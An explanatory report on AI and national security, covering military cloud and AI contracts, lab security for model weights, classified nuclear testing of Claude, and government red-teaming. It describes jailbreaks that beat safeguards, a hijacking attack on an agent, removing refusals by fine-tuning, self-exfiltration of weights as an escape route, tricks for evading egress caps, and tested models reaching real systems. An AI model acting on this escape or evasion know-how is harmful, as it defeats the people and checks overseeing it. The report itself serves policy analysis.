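Israel's military is a long-standing customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit had a huge volume of recordings to keep and search. Microsoft had reason to worry about its reputation, its privacy commitments and its staff, some of whom had been protesting against its Israeli contracts for months.

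Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, would review the Guardian's allegations, and said its standard terms prohibited the alleged use. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued other work, such as protecting Israel against cyberattacks.

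Microsoft's privacy rules stopped it from looking at what a customer had stored, so its reviewers read only its own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Microsoft's terms had banned mass surveillance all along, but the company enforced the ban only because of journalists' reporting. Reporters would find it much harder to uncover misuse of an AI model on a classified network.

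Microsoft used its leverage as a supplier by withdrawing its services from the unit, and Israel's government did not try to compel it to continue. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, quotes the Guardian's intelligence sources as saying that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's request for comment. There is no sign that the surveillance stopped when Microsoft ended its part in it.

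### The AI labs return to defence work

The frontier labs began with rules closer to those Google adopted in 2018. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons, and said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. A narrow ban on weapons still allows much military work, including logistics, intelligence analysis and shooting down hostile drones.

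Anthropic kept its general rules and negotiated exceptions to them. From June 2024 it allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking still applied to them. The exceptions let Anthropic serve these agencies without loosening its rules for the public, but the company, rather than the agencies, decided which lawful uses were acceptable.

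In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, which made Anthropic the first frontier lab to work there. Claude later became the language model in Maven's targeting software. In June 2025 Anthropic released versions for national security customers, trained to refuse less often when handling classified material. By then it had also changed its contract terms to suit the government.

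The Pentagon offered the labs much larger contracts that summer. OpenAI received one in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, followed on 14 July. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon had not promised to spend the full amount, and was for prototypes of AI systems that could carry out military and administrative tasks. xAI received its contract six days after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which suggests that the department did not consider such a failure in a public product disqualifying. Hiring four labs made the department less dependent on any one of them in principle, but it still relied on Claude on classified networks because the other labs' models had yet to be connected to them.

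Google signed a Pentagon contract five months after dropping its weapons pledge. Its April 2026 agreement for classified work was an amendment to an existing contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two red lines, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as part of its contract with the company. The relationship broke down within eight months in a dispute over removing them.

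## Security of model weights, 2023 to 2026

The contracts that four labs signed with the Pentagon in 2025 set terms for a paying customer, but they do not bind someone who steals a model's weights. Governments and labs have both wanted to prevent such theft since at least July 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House to invest in protecting unreleased weights. Since then they have disagreed about how much protection is enough, which thieves to plan for and who should pay for it.

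### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

A lab can't run its safeguard classifiers, look for abuse or close an account on a thief's computers, and it can't switch off the stolen copy or fix flaws it finds later. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200.

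Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, which rules out most amateur thieves. But a thief could publish the weights for others who have the hardware. A stolen model loses commercial value quickly because better ones appear every few months, but it remains just as able to help someone make a weapon.

Officials worry most about foreign intelligence services, above all China's, because a stolen model could quickly erase an American lead. Labs also worry about criminals, competitors and the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security in its chapter on misaligned models, among the measures that block a model's actions, because a model that could copy its own weights to an outside computer would escape its developer's control.

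Costs are another source of disagreement. The lab pays for security measures, which also slow its researchers, but much of the benefit goes to people who would be harmed if the model were stolen and who pay the lab nothing. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore buy less security than a government would want.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gave governments and labs a common scale of five security levels. A system meets a level if it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker. The report also described 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building.

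| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
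| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5 assumes an attacker with a hundred times the budget of the one assumed at SL4. RAND's researchers thought that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take at least five years and help from the national security agencies.

Labs don't publish their levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. If this is right, most labs could not yet count on stopping a well-organised criminal gang, let alone a state. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could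 adopt, while the labs' security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights may take up a terabyte or more, so a spy cannot memorise or photograph them like a password or a document. Their size also lets labs make theft harder by capping how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights.

Suppose a one-terabyte model sits behind a link capped at one gigabyte an hour. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so the transfer takes

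1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per hour = 1,000 hours, or about 41.7 days.

Without the cap, a ten-gigabit link could move the same file in about 13 minutes. The cap gives the defenders six weeks to notice the theft, though it doesn't itself stop it. If they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each day, they will catch the thief before the transfer finishes about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^41.7).

Thieves can reduce the chance of detection to about 41 per cent by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the lab's 16. This makes the model somewhat worse, but it cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer to about ten days. A cap on each link is also useless if the thief can use 40 links at once, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic.

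The servers that run a model must send answers to customers, and a thief could hide stolen weights among those answers. A busy service may send more than a gigabyte of answers an hour, or roughly 250 million tokens, the short pieces of words that a model produces. But at ten megabytes an hour, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take over 11 years, so a lab mainly has to make sure the servers can send nothing but answers freely.

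Limits on outbound bandwidth do not stop someone from carrying model weights out on a disk, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described such limits as one part of a larger set of security controls.

### Limits on people

The second defence is to let fewer people access the weights and to stop any of them from acting alone. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024. Employees would need to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval to gain temporary access to the weights. Researchers would get tools that let them work on a model without handling its files. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to help detect theft, since an honest employee would have no reason to open them.

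Requiring two people's approval helps less when many people have access. Suppose 1,000 employees can reach the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of working for a thief. The chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is about 26 per cent. With 50 employees, those chances fall to about 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that employees turn traitor independently and that traitors can find each other, which is often false. But it suggests that labs should reduce the number of people with access before they add approvals. Researchers will resist, because they work faster when they can open the files.

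### Anthropic's change on insiders

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are different from RAND's levels. Its ASL-3 standard was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, the company narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

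According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when many people can use a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft. The few employees capable of stealing the model therefore added little to the risk. The other danger, from models that automate AI research, was mainly that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

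The first part of this argument is weak. One employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. A company can also patch a jailbreak after finding it, but nobody can recall published weights. The argument would hold only if such a leak were much less likely than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic may have believed this, but the changelog gives no estimate.

Officials would probably object instead that the standard leaves out state-compromised insiders, the thieves they have most reason to expect. Clearance rules for defence contractors are based on the expectation that foreign intelligence services recruit employees. The 2023 White House commitments, which Anthropic had signed, included a programme to detect insider threats. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic signed in the summer of 2025, also calls for companies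 to plan for insider threats.

Anthropic kept its controls on employees when it changed the wording, and approval by a second person works mainly against insiders. So the change affected the company's claims about what it could stop more than its security practices. Admitting a gap is better than promising a protection that doesn't exist. But Anthropic had made ASL-3 security its own condition for releasing the model, and it loosened that condition just before it had to meet it.

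### What labs require of themselves

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The version in force since July separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

- For models that give basic help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its protections at ASL-3 or better.
- For models that can replace the world's leading experts in designing such weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND SL4. Its own plan is protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.
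- For models that can automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, with controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive. For itself, it plans ambitious security research projects, along with central logs of all critical development work that AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

The policy therefore covers insiders again, but mostly among the measures that Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, complains that the policy's goals are public aims and not commitments, and that the company itself judges whether its arguments for safety are good enough. Both points have force, since a company can't control what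 its rivals do but can decide how many of its own staff have access to model weights.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly. In the September 2025 version of its framework, it recommended SL2 for models that significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. It too addressed the stronger measures to the whole industry. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, has its own "High" and "Critical" standards and doesn't refer to RAND's scale, so outsiders can't easily compare it with the others. None of these labs has promised SL5, the only level meant to stop a state that makes the theft a top priority.

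### What the state has asked for

The American government has asked for less security than its fears would suggest. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department how they protected their weights, but set no minimum standard. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by "internal or external parties", but also lets them decide how much security to provide.

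Congress has gone further for military suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, and to put it into contracts. The framework has to cover risks from employees, supply chain tampering, and theft. It should build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the certification for contractors who hold sensitive information, and set stricter requirements where the danger is greater. Section 1512 requires a policy on attacks against the department's own AI, including model theft and jailbreak attempts.

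The new requirements would fill the gap that the older contractor rules leave around a lab's own weights, but they would reach a company only through its military contracts. They would also build on CMMC, and the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments, partly because of their cost. The largest labs could easily pay for an assessment, so cost is a poor reason to exempt them.

### The 2025 export rule on weights

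The government's most direct attempt to control weights lasted four months. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule was mainly about how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. For models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, companies would need a licence to send the weights to most of the world.

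Officials exempted open weights from the export controls because anyone could already download them. They also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, which made sense because stopping a company from exporting a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one for free.

Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, but the rule could still have reduced theft indirectly by limiting where companies could keep copies of their weights. A copy in a poorly guarded foreign data centre is easier to steal. However, an exception let firms based in the United States and a group of close allies keep weights in many countries.

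On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These objections were mostly about chips, but the decision also covered the control on model weights. Neither the labs nor the officials seem to have publicly debated whether to keep that control. In June 2026, the department restricted two of Anthropic's models through an order to a single company.

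### Foreign staff and outside evaluators

Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so putting weights under export control makes nationality the test of who can be trusted. This affects frontier labs because they employ many researchers from abroad. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

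Officials have some reason for suspicion. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had pasted the material into a notes program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files were so small that a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped them.

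But nationality is a crude test. Foreign intelligence services can also bribe or blackmail Americans, and a lab that excluded foreigners would lose some of the people who build its defences. Controls based on an employee's job and behaviour apply to everyone, including citizens, whom a nationality rule would not screen. However, they can miss a foreign government's threats against a researcher's family at home, which a lab is badly placed to discover. Officials have the intelligence to detect such threats, so the White House's offer to help vet labs' staff, made in its 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, could be useful to both sides.

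Outside evaluators are better at testing models for dangerous behaviour when they have deep access, but each of them is another person whom a thief could recruit. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to outside evaluators including METR and SecureBio. Most testing requires only the ability to question a model, so a lab can reduce the risk by not sharing the weights.

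Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models, running without their cyber safeguards for a test, gained access to real computer systems because an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment. Nobody stole any weights, but a lab that gives outside testers a model without its safeguards depends on their security to contain it.

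### Government copies and open weights

A government that wants a model on a classified network usually needs its own copy of the weights. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), a blog post, an OpenAI representative took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer has no internet connection, so nobody could send the weights over a network.

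A machine on a classified government network is probably harder for a foreign hacker to reach than a lab's own servers. But each copy of the weights is another target, and the lab can no longer see who uses the copy on that network or limit what leaves it. The lab must rely on cleared government staff, some of whom have leaked secrets before. The government has good reason to keep the lab's staff and monitoring tools off the network, so the two sides can't both supervise the same copy.

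Open-weight releases make it less clear that protecting weights is worthwhile. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are fully open. If an open model can do the same damage as a closed one, guarding the closed one protects little beyond its owner's business. The case for security therefore depends on closed models being more capable than open ones, and it is strongest for the newest closed models.

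In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build a model more powerful than any American one. A ban on what American businesses download would do nothing to prevent that, but theft of American weights could help such a government directly.

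### The delay to Anthropic's next model

By late 2026 Anthropic no longer considered its security good enough for its next generation of models. On 30 November Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no theft or other incident had prompted the delay.

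Delaying training, and not just release, makes sense for security because a lab saves copies of the weights throughout training, and thieves could steal them long before any customer sees the model. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, but that was because its misuse classifiers were not good enough.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

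Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Officials who fear losing the lead could cite the same figures as a reason not to pause. But theft of the weights would erase that lead, so a six-week pause to protect them may be worthwhile if the security work succeeds.

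Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have admired the caution, or thought a six-week delay too short to matter.

The government did not order the delay. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, so the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. He has proposed that Congress give part of that power to the federal centre that tests AI models, which could then decide when any lab's training should pause.

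## Classified testing of AI models, 2023 to 2025

Amodei wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff can test models for most dangers with unclassified questions. Nuclear weapons are harder to test for because the people who know which answers would help a bomb-maker mostly work for governments. American law forbids them to share this knowledge with an AI company, and explaining exactly what a model must never say would reveal it.

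Labs also have reasons to hold back, since handing over a model adds to the risk of theft and sharing customers' real conversations would break the lab's promises to them. Anthropic and the US Energy Department partly avoided both problems in 2024 and 2025.

### Restricted Data

Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. According to the US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified.

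Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that information can be Restricted Data no matter who produces it or how. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States risks a fine and prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to do so.

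In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on interviews and public material. Government lawyers conceded that the facts were public but argued that the article set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, blocked publication. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar material.

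A language model does something like what Morland did, since it learns from a vast amount of public text and combines it on request. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gives out bomb instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has never seen a classified document. If anyone can extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights might be classified from the moment they are created. With a hosted model, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be classified. A good filter may therefore protect the developer legally as well as protect the public.

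Zhang and Henderson also point out that a court might treat a lab's public warnings about nuclear risk as evidence that it had reason to expect harm. If they are right, labs have a legal incentive to say less about the danger, which is the opposite of what the disclosure rule in *Boyle* was meant to encourage.

### Claude in a top secret setting

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for U.S. nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for Anthropic. Its staff red-teamed the model, or tried to make it misbehave, to see whether it would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot ran until February 2025 and included a newer model, Claude 3.5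 Sonnet.

Testing in a secure setting let NNSA's experts ask questions they could not have typed into the public version. It also meant that Anthropic did not disclose the experts' findings.

In October 2024 President Biden made this kind of work government policy in a national security memorandum (White House, 2024). He told the Energy Department to build facilities that could test models using Restricted Data, and to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers were to evaluate the model as received and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous. At least once a year, the department was to report to the president on its findings and whether any fixes were needed.

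### From secret knowledge to a filter

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard. Anthropic, which announced the result on 21 August 2025, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
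2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that flags worrying conversations.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The Energy Department had already used a similar method in its booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, which helps readers recognise unmarked secrets without being a guide to the secrets themselves. An indicator can identify subjects that deserve attention without explaining why a particular detail matters.

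An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had generated more than 300 artificial prompts, rather than using prompts from real users, to protect privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the two sets overlapped, the scores would overstate its accuracy.

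### When almost every request is harmless

The three published figures also reveal the mix of prompts. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 per cent of worrying prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test. If *c* is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

0.052 × *c* = 0.038, so *c* ≈ 0.73.

About 80 of the 300 test prompts, or about 27 per cent, were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

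Real traffic has the opposite mix. Suppose that 100 conversations in every 10 million are genuine attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. That number is invented, but Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, and the false alarms would depend on the error rate:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are genuine |
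|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 360,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless conversations, 99 per cent of its flags would be false. Anthropic would have needed to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a mistake to show that the error rate was as low as 0.001 per cent.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic has a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. A second step like this can make up for a weak classifier. In the middle row of the table, a review that cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept every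 genuine flag would leave about 100 false alarms beside 95 real cases. A company could reasonably give that list to human investigators, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red team. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red team didn't know the classifier was running. Anthropic did not say how many of these prompts there were or how many the classifier missed.

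*Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reported a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop. This is a good argument against the fear that Claude will recite a classified document, but a weaker one against the fear that it will assemble public facts, as Phillips and Morland did. NNSA spent a year testing whether Claude could do that well enough to matter, and the results are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can settle the argument in public.

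### The 2024 agreements

Labs and governments could share more outside the nuclear field. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, also set up in 2023, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

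In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum divided the testing among agencies. The US AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified testing for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and the NSA would run classified tests of offensive hacking. In November the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), through which the agencies would design tests and red-team models together. Its first members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

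All of this testing was voluntary for the labs. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What the joint tests found

The American and British institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024, shortly before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The capability results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* were not alarming, though Mythos would be far more capable eighteen months later. The model solved 32.5 per cent of the 40 American hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. On the easier British challenges it solved 36 per cent, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model.

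The safeguards did worse. Publicly available jailbreaks got past them in most of the American tests, and the British testers also got past them routinely. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model. They later published most of the results, but the British institute withheld its biology findings. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together that December.

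By 2025 the testers were working alongside the companies' engineers for months at a time. In July CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique that hijacks the AI itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

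The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's safeguards, one that works on almost any forbidden request, and the company restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several other weaknesses.

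Both companies gave the testers far more access than a criminal would have. The testers could use versions of the models without safeguards and see how the monitoring systems judged each attempt. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. These conditions help testers find flaws, but they make the results a less reliable guide to how often real attackers would succeed. The British testers thought OpenAI's safeguards were much stronger by the end, partly because anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many alarms.

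Most of what the public knows about this testing comes from the companies, which have little reason to describe weaknesses they couldn't fix. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the two companies' websites for details.

### Two institutes change their names

Both governments renamed their institutes in the first half of 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would not work on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and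 its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

The institute's decision to drop its focus on bias seems to conflict with its original brief. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he wanted it to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent for *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether anyone would now deal with these harms. Kyle (2025) partly answered this concern ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which named other programmes in his department that worked on bias. He also wrote that the government could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves, so loss of control stayed on the British list of risks.

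Khlaaf had a different worry, that a quick check "under the banner of security" might let frontier models into defence work before they were ready. Khlaaf also thought the evaluators needed to be independent of the industry.

The American change came on 3 June with the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), in which Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would run voluntary, unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

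Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old mission continuing under a new name. Judging by the tests the labs have described, MacKenzie was closer to right. CAISI was attacking ChatGPT Agent within weeks of the change, and it tested Fable 5 in 2026. But Biden's list included models acting on their own, discrimination, privacy and free expression, and Lutnick's did not. The words "such as" in Lutnick's list leave room for other risks, but loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so an agency that looks for demonstrable risks will probably look for it less.

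### Learning from a secret result, and contesting it

A lab can learn from a classified test that officials are worried about a subject, and perhaps get a list of warning signs. It may not learn which answer worried them or how much that answer would have helped a bomb-maker. Employees with the right clearances could hear more, but they couldn't explain it to colleagues who lack clearances. If officials ask for a broader filter, the lab can count the extra harmless conversations it blocks but can't judge what harm the change prevents.

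The public can check the arithmetic on Anthropic's published rates, but not the indicators, the prompts or the year of red-teaming behind them. Other labs may learn more, since Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, for fear of helping the wrong people. That is a sensible precaution, but it keeps outsiders from checking the work, whereas with DES they could at least examine the tables.

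A lab has few ways to contest a classified finding. Under Biden's testing rules, the US institute gave developers findings and recommendations, but they had no right to see the evidence or to appeal. Even the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981 had offered authors a panel of five to hear disputes. Labs could still ignore the institute's advice because its tests were voluntary. They would also struggle to contest the NSA's classified threshold for reviewing models in 2026.

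A lab has less freedom with Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act applies whether or not the lab has agreed to any testing. If a court follows the *Progressive* ruling, which is not binding, the lab can't defend itself by showing that the facts are public. The lab also can't declassify anything itself, because under the US Code (2019) officials decide what leaves the category, in some cases the Energy Department and the Pentagon together. The lab's best chance would be to make the government prove its case before a judge, who could read the secret evidence even if the lab's own engineers could not.

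## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, September 2025 to March 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department announced their filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. A month later the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on what the military could do with Claude. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a danger to national security.

An unusual amount of this negotiation is public because Anthropic sued, and both sides' emails and sworn statements became evidence. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the company's two cases, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled mainly for Anthropic, but her account relies largely on facts the government did not dispute.

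### What the military already had

The military had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that can stop harmful use as it happens, and a usage policy. Claude Gov kept only a weak form of the second layer, a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

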